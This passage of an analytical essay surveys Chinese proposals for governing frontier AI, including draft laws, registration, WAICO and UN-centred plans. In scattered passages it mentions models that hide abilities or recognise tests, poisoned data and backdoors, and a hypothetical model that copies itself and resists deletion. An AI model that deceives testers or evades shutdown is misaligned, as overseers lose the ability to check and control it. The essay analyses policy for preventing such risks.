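It is also unclear who would carry out the checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state-television report on a national radio website, Li Yangchun (李阳春) of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-level system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei (王志伟), an official at a CAC technical centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components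 and the strength of models' safety guardrails. If regular tests for these ordinary engineering problems are missing, tests for a model that hides its abilities are probably further off.

### What the draft AI laws would require

A national AI law could make this kind of guidance binding. China has no such law, but three groups of legal scholars have written well-known drafts.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) produced a Model Artificial Intelligence Law. According to Zhang and colleagues, it would require providers to assess their models' risks before and during deployment, and to manage them through systems set up in advance. Zhang Linghan and other law professors published a second draft law in March 2024. This draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, specifies when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse.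 According to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), it also gives special attention to "critical AI".

Scholars at Nanjing University released the third draft in April 2026. They want a short "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations, so their draft is 13 pages, less than half as long as the others. Article 25 would ban uses such as terrorism, harm to national security, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Article 26 would class other activities as high-risk, including the use of AI in critical infrastructure, courts and healthcare.

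The Nanjing draft addresses frontier models only indirectly. Article 26 also covers AI whose capabilities could set off a systemic risk, and lists capabilities such as automated decision-making, large-scale dissemination and "social mobilization". A frontier model could well qualify. However, the list doesn't include the capabilities that researchers such as Yao and Zeng fear most, which are helping people build weapons and evading shutdown. The lead author, Chen Kun (陈坤), has argued for three further laws alongside the basic one, including one on risk regulation. Rules on frontier models would fit naturally in the risk law, but they would then have to wait for a second law to be passed.

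None of these drafts is binding, and an official law doesn't seem close. According to Geopolitechs, Zhang Linghan pointed out that the State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 work plans but dropped it in 2025. The national legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that one would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

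The worry about rigidity is reasonable, since a threshold written into a statute in 2024 would probably be outdated by now. But this worry is a better argument against a long, detailed law than against the Nanjing approach, because ministries can revise regulations much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

### Adding catastrophic risks to the existing rules

Researchers who don't want to wait for an AI law can point to existing rules. China has had an algorithm register since 2022. The CAC's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI also require companies to register a public-facing model and pass a security assessment before release if the model could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers the well-known chatbots.

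A national standard of April 2025 describes the assessment. A company first has to document that its training data is compliant, that it followed the rules for labelling data and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the model in use. The model then has to pass tests for 31 risks, some with numerical pass marks. Regulators therefore know which companies offer which models, see evidence before the public gets access and can refuse approval. A safety regulator starting from nothing would need years to acquire those powers.

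Zhang and colleagues propose adding two conditions for approval. Each developer would have to maintain a frontier safety policy, a document in which it commits in advance to specific safeguards if its models reach specific dangerous capabilities. At a minimum, the policy would have to cover several thresholds that the developer's current model hasn't reached. The developer would also have to test the model for catastrophic risks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. These changes would make a framework that is now voluntary part of getting permission to launch a product.

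They fit the proposal into the system that China uses for earthquakes and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases:

| Phase | What it could mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers write safety policies and set up channels for reporting incidents to the government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test models regularly and look out for suspicious requests, while data centres watch for AI systems copying themselves |
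| Response and rescue | Developers restrict access to a dangerous model, and data centres cut off its computing power |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Developers investigate what went wrong without assigning blame, update their policies and rehearse for the next emergency |

Safety policies mostly serve the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare regular testing to monitoring seismic activity, which gives people some warning before damage occurs.

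The proposal's main advantage is that Chinese leaders have already asked for something like it. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, the government's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 has since issued emergency guidelines for generative AI that use the same four phases, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. According to Concordia AI, the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks, which the proposal would cover.

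Four of the proposal's six authors work at Chinese universities, while the other two are at Williams College in the United States and at Oxford. Two organisations outside China, the ERA Fellowship and the Centre for the Governance of AI, supported the work. The authors acknowledge that safety policies only cover dangers that somebody has thought of and can measure, and that companies that audit themselves may report less than they find. They cite the failures of voluntary policies elsewhere as a reason to make China's compulsory. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

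A more basic gap is that registration applies to services for the public, so a company could presumably use a powerful model internally for months without registering it. METR's warning about rogue deployments concerned such internal models. China's new ethics rules partly close this gap. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued final measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to have AI ethics committees review projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a further expert review. These binding requirements apply well before a model reaches the public.

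### Do these rules only police content?

Sceptics can object that this system exists to control what AI says, and that is largely how it is used now. To pass the security assessment, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues concede that current measures mainly target content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Under the earlier draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, even the ethics committees must confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party.

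The proponents answer that the legal powers don't depend on what regulators test for. An official who can block a chatbot for a political answer could also block it for giving good advice on growing anthrax. Some evidence suggests that regulators are moving in this direction. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that in 2026 the government turned its attention from the content AI produces to what it does. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao sees a similar shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules in that year's measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI.

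The spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, tested this in early 2026. After Chinese companies and local governments adopted it, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national cyber emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The restrictions were a response to the agent's behaviour and had little to do with censorship. But regulators acted only after the agent had spread widely, whereas a frontier safety policy is supposed to take effect beforehand.

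Regulators could use the same powers against catastrophic risks, as the proponents say, but the change would be harder than they make it sound. A censor can tell whether a model breaks a rule by reading its answers, but testing for the deception that Yao warned about takes different experts and methods.

Regulators would also have to make developers test for catastrophic risks, which they have so far avoided doing. In February 2024, a draft of the security requirements told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard, published more than a year later, lists 31 risks, which cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. AI Safety in China described the first national AI security standards, published that year, as continuing to focus on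 current harms.

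## What do they propose that China start internationally?

Stricter testing in China would cover only the models offered there, but a dangerous model could come from anywhere. The Chinese state's international proposals mostly offer developing countries training, technology and a bigger say in how the world governs AI. Chinese researchers instead want countries to test frontier models together and warn each other about incidents. In one version, governments could also jointly stop dangerous research in an emergency.

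### From a list of principles to WAICO

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Under its short list of principles, governments should keep AI under human control, test systems according to how risky they are, and discuss an international AI body at the United Nations. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two more principles, that countries should respect each other's sovereignty over AI and that AI should be a global public good. The sovereignty principle matters for safety because an organisation that applies it strictly can't inspect a laboratory unless the host government agrees.

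The initiative didn't commit China to any particular next step. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the keynote speech at that year's WAIC, lists the steps that followed, nearly all of which concern development. China promoted a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, published a plan on the same subject, announced an initiative for international cooperation on applying AI, and proposed WAICO.

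The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more detailed. It calls AI an "international public good". One of its 13 points is about safety, and asks governments to assess risks promptly, build a system for testing AI, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The worried researchers want all of this too. But the plan doesn't specify who would run the tests, which models they would cover or what China would do before anyone else, and no ministry publicly took responsibility for it.

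WAICO has progressed much further. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on the day the plan appeared, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Less than a year later, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Representatives of five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed at a meeting on July 31, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

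SESEC lists 37 members, including those five. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The larger members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa. The United States, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and all European Union countries are absent.

The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). A Council of members takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO has three priorities:

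- It will help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
- It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source projects together.
- It will support the UN's work on AI and on sustainable development.

The agreement's aims include safe AI, but the priorities don't include testing frontier models or inspecting the companies that build them. The Council can set up working groups, so it could presumably create one on loss of control without renegotiating the agreement, but there is no sign yet that it plans to.

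In November 2026 China became the first country to ratify the agreement creating WAICO, after its legislature's standing committee approved it, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO has 38 founding members and is still preparing to become fully operational. WAICO is based in Shanghai, but only China's legislature has approved the agreement so far, and it is too early to judge the organization's work.

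Observers disagree about what WAICO is for. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short commentaries on WAIC 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI. She finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to create technology organisations, but won't believe that it is gaining support until a broader range of countries signs up. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the quiet adoption of Chinese-led standards.

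For catastrophic risk, WAICO's membership is a bigger problem than the motive behind the organisation. China is the only member with several developers near the frontier, so a WAICO rule on frontier AI would in practice restrict mostly Chinese companies. China could in principle use WAICO to bind itself publicly before the 37 other members, but they joined for training and technology and have little reason to ask China to do so.

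### What Xi offered in July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi made three promises in the WAIC keynote. Over five years, China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

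China can initiate these actions itself, since it would pay for them and nobody else has to go first. They are also easy to check, because anyone can count courses and centres. But they are fairly small: the training comes to about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and none of the three promises restrains a frontier developer.

On safety, Xi asked countries for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that it settles what Chinese leaders mean by "controllable" AI, which can also mean AI that is politically controlled, secure against hackers or made in China. An essay in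 the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to use a broad meaning, in which people keep their own judgement and power.

In the same passage, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. Countries that wanted to follow Xi's lead on loss of control of AI would therefore find that issue tied to a dispute over chips.

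Alongside the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission issued an action plan on AI development cooperation, and the CAC issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Agents are much closer to what the researchers fear than weather warnings are. But the CAC's initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which suggests that each country would keep its own rules.

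### Zeng Yi's plan for the United Nations

The researchers' most ambitious plan is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge produced for the World Internet Conference. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and several foreign universities. The writing group came entirely from organisations in Beijing, so this is more a Chinese plan with foreign participation than a joint one. It borrows a lot of official language but isn't a state document.

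The plan has four parts, on safety, inclusion, responsibilities and the role of the UN. The safety part first addresses the speed of technical change. Countries would form a network to monitor new AI capabilities, and developers would report safety incidents to it. Countries would also test the most advanced models together and publish the results regularly. Standards bodies would review their safety standards on a fixed schedule, and major economies would take the lead in accepting each other's test results. To counter misuse, the plan proposes a common scale for grading risks, a shared database for tracing AI-generated content and standard procedures for cross-border investigations. It offers China's 2025 labelling rules for AI-generated content as a model.

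For dangers that could threaten human survival, the plan adds four measures that go much further than any Chinese state proposal. Governments would agree to prevent humans from losing control of AI, with special requirements for any use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical or missile work. They would monitor frontier models worldwide and write international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms. They would also create an emergency mechanism that could suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or halt a dangerous deployment.

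Suppose that a joint test found a new model copying itself to other computers and resisting deletion. The plan's mechanisms would fit together roughly like this:

1. The testers report the result to the monitoring network.
2. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI helps to classify the risk and issue a warning.
3. Because the risk could spread across the world, discussion moves up from technical experts to national representatives and, if necessary, heads of government.
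4. Governments act together to suspend the research or stop the deployment.

The fourth step matters most, but the plan gives the least detail about it. It doesn't set a trigger, such as the red lines that IDAIS scientists have proposed, or specify how many governments must agree, how fast they must decide or what happens if the developer's own government refuses. It cites the World Health Organization's emergency committee as a precedent, but that committee gives advice, and countries can ignore the recommendations that follow. Fast, authoritative advice would still be useful in an AI emergency, but it couldn't force a suspension.

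The plan's second part, on inclusion, starts from a UN count that 118 of 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven took part in all of them. The plan proposes development funds for AI, debt relief for countries that meet targets for building technical capacity, and controlled transfers of algorithms, data and computing power. It would also assign duties according to each country's level of development, as the UN climate convention does, with the leading developers responsible for assessing frontier models.

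It isn't obvious how heavy China's duties would be under this plan. The climate convention counts China as a developing country, and Beijing still describes it as one, so China could claim lighter duties. But the plan also mentions technical capacity, and by that measure China's duties would be among the heaviest in the world. A Chinese offer to accept the heavier duties would be a meaningful first step, but the plan doesn't include one.

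The first two parts are also in some tension. The plan criticises export controls and calls for computing power to reach poorer countries, but it also calls for international rules on computing power to prevent misuse. These aims can be combined, as they are at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the plan praises. The IAEA helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and carries out inspections to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. An AI version would need similar conditions for whoever receives the chips, and the plan doesn't set any.

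Under the third part, governments would set up testing and certification for high-risk systems, companies would have to disclose information and accept audits, and research institutes would test models independently. An international mechanism would regularly review whether countries had kept their commitments and publish its findings. Countries that broke their commitments or withdrew would damage their reputations. Governments and companies could also use binding arbitration.

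Reputational damage is a weak sanction for this purpose. A government that believes a frontier model will give it a lasting military or economic advantage probably won't abandon the model to avoid a bad review. The plan's own complaint that some major countries dominate international agendas or withdraw from them as they please partly supports this point.

The fourth part brings all of this under the UN. At first, UN bodies that already work on AI, such as UNESCO on ethics and the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards, would coordinate better. They would share an agenda based on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. Later, the UN General Assembly could give a mandate to a stronger platform built around the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies. The platform would set standards and have some power to oversee them, and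 international conventions would gradually make them binding.

The case for the UN is that it has legitimacy, since nearly every country belongs to it and countries are more likely to accept rules they helped write. The case against it is mostly that it is slow and has limited power to bind governments. A General Assembly mandate wouldn't itself be binding, so binding rules would have to come from conventions, which apply only to countries that ratify them. According to the plan, international negotiations take years while AI changes within months or even weeks. The plan proposes updating standards regularly, but governments would first have to agree on the body that updates them.

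### What changed in the 2026 report

A year later, the same programme published a much more modest report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. It covers only frontier AI and leaves out military uses. It defines the frontier by what systems can do, with no fixed threshold for computing power, and includes both frontier models and the agents and robots built on them.

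The 2025 plan relied largely on comparisons with other international bodies. The new report has evidence about what governments can already do. The writing group used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier risks as of August 31, 2026. Most had rules and institutions, but far fewer could test, check and respond:

- Fewer than 40% had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits.
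- About a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.
- Fewer than 30% could routinely notify other countries of risks, share cases and hold joint exercises.

China is one of the 24 countries, but much of the comparison is by income group, and China is in the upper-middle group with countries such as Mexico and Thailand. The group's average is therefore a poor guide to China. Relying on public information can also make a government that publishes many rules but enforces few look better than it is, so the low figures for practical work are more convincing than the high ones for institutions.

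Because of these results, the report's five recommendations concentrate on the gaps. Countries should coordinate how they evaluate models, verify safety promises, report and respond to incidents, and govern agents and open-weight models. They should also share tools with countries that lack them.

The recommendation on verification is the most useful for any international agreement, and it has three levels. At the first and simplest level, a reviewer compares a developer's promises with its records. At the second, testers check how the model and the system around it behave. The third uses technical evidence, such as hardware that can confirm what it is running, or audits that don't expose private data. The recommendation for the third level is only that countries "explore" it.

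Each level catches something the previous one could miss. A company might have perfect paperwork for a model that fails its tests. Andrew Yao worries that a model might also pass its tests because it recognises them. Hardware checks wouldn't necessarily solve that, because they could show which model a data centre was running or how much computing power a training run used, but not whether the model was honest.

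The report proposes common forms for reporting incidents, specialist contacts in each country, deadlines for responding, and exercises modelled on those for epidemics. For agents, it recommends limits on the tools they can use, human confirmation of important actions, and ways to stop an agent and reverse what it has done. It also recommends that developers release open-weight models in stages, depending on the models' capabilities and the risk of misuse. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so staged release would affect them a great deal. It is also the recommendation China could most easily adopt on its own.

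The recommendations leave out the central idea of 2025, a UN platform with powers of oversight. The UN would continue its work on capacity building and dialogue, while countries would keep their different systems but make their tests and reporting forms compatible. They also replace the emergency mechanism for suspending research with contacts, deadlines and rehearsals.

The new report also ranks catastrophe below its most pressing concerns, which are crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems. It says people still don't understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe. This ranking is close to CAICT's from the year before, and CAICT's staff contributed to both reports. The practical advice is better than CAICT's, though. It recommends that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set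 thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. The report also calls for international research on losing control of superintelligence.

Countries can start the joint tests and incident exercises in the 2026 report as pilots next year, without a treaty or a UN vote. But a government that finds a serious problem in another country's model would have nobody to appeal to, and the report attaches no penalty to failing a check. The 2025 plan at least addressed the possibility that somebody might have to order a halt. The 2026 report describes itself as a scholarly assessment that doesn't represent any individual, institution or country, so its modest recommendations don't commit the Chinese government or the companies whose staff contributed.

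### A smaller summit of leading AI countries

Some of the same people co-authored a quite different design. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) recommend how to continue the summits that began at Bletchley. The main authors are from Oxford, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is a main co-author. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Brian Tse are among the secondary co-authors. Velasco and colleagues warn that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation, so the memo is weak evidence of what Xue or Zeng wants in detail.

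Its central recommendation is to keep the summits focused on the most capable AI systems, since no other forum is dedicated to them. The summits would have two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI and would be open only to countries that met criteria such as having leading developers, a concentration of expert talent or developed regulation. The leading companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public and would include many more countries.

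Hosts would have less freedom than they do now. Countries in Track 1 would bid to hold a summit, and the group would vote on the host two years ahead, rotating between regions where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" to pass on experience and keep the agenda consistent. A Track 1 committee would maintain a multi-year plan, while the host would set the agenda for Track 2 and have the final say on what its summit produced. A small permanent team would support each host. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check whether countries and companies had kept earlier promises.

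This is partly a response to how much the agendas of the early summits depended on their hosts. Britain and South Korea concentrated on advanced AI, while France added subjects such as culture and the future of work. Velasco and colleagues worry that future hosts may know less about advanced AI, and that the summits will lose focus.

China would almost certainly meet the criteria for Track 1, and could then bid to host. As host, it could bring together the countries that are missing from WAICO, most importantly the United States. But the other countries would have to vote for its bid, so China can't take this first step alone. The only thing holding countries to their promises would be the embarrassment of admitting at the next meeting that nothing had happened.

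Zeng's name is on both this memo and the 2025 UN plan, but the two conflict. The UN plan objects to "small cliques" that write exclusive rules. Track 1 is a small group by design, because a conversation among the few countries that build frontier AI is likely to go faster than one among all 193 UN members. The memo's second track and regular contact with the UN are meant to reduce this conflict, but a country outside Track 1 could fairly reply that the group making the decisions still excludes it. For extreme risks, it seems better to start with the smaller group, since an agreement among the main developers would cover most of the danger, and then extend that agreement to other countries through the UN.

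### Who would move first?

In April 2026 the 16 Chinese scientific associations mentioned earlier also asked for an open and inclusive global framework. In September the Chinese legal scholar Liao Fan (廖凡) proposed a plan for regulation centred on the UN.

The main proposals differ most in how specific they are about China's own part:

| Proposal | What China would do first | What others would do | How anyone would check | What is missing |
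|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative and Action Plan | Publish principles and invite support | Adopt similar principles and cooperate through the UN | No procedure | Named duties, deadlines and a responsible body |
| WAICO | Host the organisation and ratify first | Ratify and join its projects | No inspections among its priorities | Other leading AI countries and a programme on frontier risks |
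| Xi's promises at WAIC 2026 | Provide training, regional centres and weather warnings | Send trainees and use the systems | Count what China delivers | Any limit on frontier AI |
| World Internet Conference plan, 2025 | Nothing specific to China | Test models together, report incidents and join conventions | Published reviews that affect a country's reputation | A trigger and a decision-maker for emergencies |
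| World Internet Conference report, 2026 | Nothing specific to China | Run joint tests, pilots and exercises | Records, behavioural tests and perhaps hardware | Consequences for failing a check |
| AI summit memo | Join Track 1 and perhaps bid to host | Vote on hosts and follow a shared agenda | Meetings between summits | Penalties for breaking promises |

The Chinese state has said what China would do first, but almost none of it reduces the risk of losing control of AI. The researchers have described measures that might, but they address them to "the international community", "major economies" or "all parties". This is normal for an international report, especially one with contributors from dozens of organisations. It also means that Chinese officials have no request naming China to respond to.

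China could take several first steps that are missing from these proposals. It could invite foreign testers to examine a leading Chinese model using the 2026 report's methods, which would need a company's cooperation as well as the government's. It could report a serious incident at a Chinese laboratory to other governments before it had to, though that would mean admitting a failure in public. It could also ask WAICO's Council for a working group on loss of control, which would require very little of China.

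## What reasons do they give for China to act first?

Chinese researchers rarely argue explicitly that China should act first. Their essays and interviews mostly argue that AI is dangerous, that China and the United States are both responsible for it, and that they should cooperate. Xue Lan comes closest to making a case for Chinese leadership. The others argue that both powers should act, which doesn't by itself imply that China should act even if the United States doesn't.

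Some of their reasons are about reducing harm to people, and others are about national standing, meaning China's influence, reputation and markets. Standing can be a good reason to host a conference or found an organisation, but it gives China little reason to hold back a dangerous model.

### Uncontrolled AI would harm China too

The simplest argument appeals to China's own survival:

1. AI that escapes human control, or that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, could do harm anywhere in the world.
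2. China would suffer whether the AI was Chinese or foreign, and whoever was ahead in the AI race.
3. China therefore has a reason of its own to prevent such AI.

Zeng Yi defends the first premise at greatest length in the February 2026 China Daily article on superintelligence. The article consists of excerpts from what Zeng told Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, and the editors note that the views aren't necessarily those of China Daily. Zeng describes superintelligence as something like a life form, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people mostly couldn't follow. He says that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

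Zeng also doubts that training models on people's feedback, today's main method of giving them human values, would work on a superintelligence. He would prefer a superintelligence that developed moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, but he calls this an ideal. His claim about consciousness is the most doubtful part, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a system with no inner experience could still pursue a harmful goal.

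The 2025 World Internet Conference plan's figures on how far AI risks spread give the argument little support. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that recorded AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but over 60% concerned issues such as digital security, privacy and transparency, which are far from catastrophic. They also cite the EU cybersecurity agency's count of 11,079 attacks in a year, of which only 322, or about 3%, affected several member states. A better reason to accept the first premise is that software and pathogens both cross borders easily.

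The second premise is that no winner of the AI race can escape the risks of AI, a view Chen (2026) cites from a Chinese expert in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. This seems right for loss of control, because the makers of an uncontrollable system can't control it either. It is less clearly right for misuse, because the country with the best AI might also have the best defences.

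The conclusion is well supported for Chinese models, because a rule that stops a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model protects people in China even if no other country copies it. The argument also gives China a reason to want restraint on American models, but China has no direct way to bring that about.

Fu Ying's argument counts against acting alone. At the Paris summit, she said that AI could beat humankind if countries confronted it on their own (CGTN, 2025). In the text that China-US Focus published, she imagines a graph on which the steeply rising curve of technological progress crosses the falling line of US–China relations. She wants the two countries to cooperate, but she doesn't discuss what China should do if they can't. Zeng similarly says in China Daily that building the first superintelligence might not take international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone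 would.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions about AI to be made inside China and the United States, based on national and political self-interest. If so, the researchers are more likely to persuade officials by arguing that AI could harm China than by appealing to a duty to humanity.

But officials would first have to believe that AI might become uncontrollable. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That view has since shifted somewhat. In mid-November, the Party's theory journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal accepted something like Zeng's premise but didn't call for the slowdown he advises.

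### The countries with the best AI owe the most restraint

Zeng's second argument is moral. He says in the China Daily interview that countries with advanced AI "bear a greater responsibility and obligation" to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence without rules. He implies that responsibility grows with the power to cause or prevent harm. By that reasoning, China, as one of the two leading AI countries, has more responsibility than almost any other country.

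Other researchers share this view. Fu, in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, recalls telling a forum in Beijing in 2019 that China and the United States had significant responsibilities as the leading countries in AI. A contributor to a Tsinghua CISS publication writes that both countries must reduce the risks because their decisions affect the dangers everyone faces. Xue writes that China joined earlier industrial revolutions only after the technologies had matured, but this time it is in the leading group and must explore the way forward, as Europe and America once did.

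But a duty proportional to capability falls first on the United States. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, cites Stanford University's count of 59 notable AI models released by American institutions in 2025 and 35 by Chinese ones. A Chinese official could accept Zeng's whole argument about responsibility and still wait for the United States to act first.

A duty to reduce AI risk supports acting first only if it doesn't depend on what others do. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua comes close to describing such a duty in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), writing that China and the United States may never be partners in AI but share a responsibility not to become "joint contributors" to existential risk. One country can stop contributing to a risk even if others continue, though Xiao doesn't draw that conclusion. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026),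 written before President Trump's visit to China, Xiao criticizes Washington's talk of winning a race and asks for cooperation.

In the 2026 World Internet Conference report, Qiao and colleagues propose a more practical standard, under which each party's responsibilities reflect how much control it actually has over models, access to them and their uses. By that standard, China is responsible for what Chinese laboratories build, whether or not the United States deals with what its own laboratories build. This is probably the best basis for a Chinese duty to act first, although Qiao and colleagues ask all parties to act together and don't single out China.

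If an AI treaty would be hard to verify, China has a reason to start with domestic rules, since it can inspect its own laboratories without anyone's permission. Fu doesn't make this argument either, but her essay contains the material for it. Much of it reviews *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. She recounts how Washington and Moscow agreed on nuclear arms control and verification after long negotiations, and repeats the book's warning that AI will be harder to inspect because software leaves few physical traces and can run on any networked computer. Verification may be easier for frontier models than the book suggests, because training them takes so much computing power. Xue thinks that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to do it.

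### The United States isn't leading

Xue's case for Chinese leadership comes from an interview with People's Daily, published in late July 2026 and translated into English by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026). His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI needs countries at the technological frontier to lead on its governance.
2. China and the United States are the two countries at the frontier.
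3. There is little reason to expect more from the United States at present.
4. China has the companies, the skilled people and the political will.
5. China's leadership is therefore "all the more important".

Unlike the appeals to shared responsibility, this argument does reach the conclusion that China should go ahead without waiting.

The premise about the United States was reasonable when Xue gave the interview, but it has since weakened. Pekingnology noted that the two governments were reportedly planning talks on AI safety for mid-September, the first of their kind since Trump returned to office. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Jacquesthibs points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Without details, the announcement doesn't show that the United States has taken up leadership,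 but it makes the claim that there is "little reason to expect more" harder to defend.

The argument that China should act because the United States is absent from AI governance would also lose its force if the United States returned. A dangerous Chinese model would be just as dangerous to China under any American president, so researchers who want lasting rules in China would do better to argue from that danger.

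The first premise is doubtful too, because a country can bring others together without being at the frontier. Britain convened the Bletchley summit without having the most advanced AI companies. Restraining frontier developers does require being at the frontier, since only their own government has full authority over them. Xue's argument therefore suits rules for Chinese laboratories better than international meetings, but he applies it mostly to the meetings.

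Fu also complains that the US administration discourages high-technology cooperation with China and has shown little willingness to discuss AI governance. But she concludes that major powers mustn't put narrow self-interest first, which is more an appeal to the US than a plan for China.

### China can make rules quickly

In the same interview, Xue says that no other country is as proactive as China about guiding AI, and that China "quickly introduces relevant laws and regulations" when a problem emerges. Xue implies that the country that can regulate fastest should act first because AI changes so fast.

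China's record gives this some support. Fu lists China's 2019 principles for AI governance, its 2020 global data security initiative, its 2021 and 2022 position papers on military AI and AI ethics, and its later rules for recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. One government can also bind its own companies much sooner than the UN can negotiate a treaty.

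But a quick reaction isn't much use if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. Xue seems to recognise this, since he says elsewhere in the interview that advance preparation is essential because a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami". He also says that rule-making has to be cautious and deliberate, so it tends to lag behind technology, which doesn't fit well with his praise of Chinese speed. Regulators restricted the AI agent OpenClaw only after it had spread, which suggests that China's speed so far lies in responding to problems rather than preventing them.

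The leadership seems to want to change this. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Xi treated AI safety as a critical part of national security at a Politburo study session on public security in February 2025. The session grouped AI risks with disasters and unsafe food, and favoured "preemptive prevention" for all of them.

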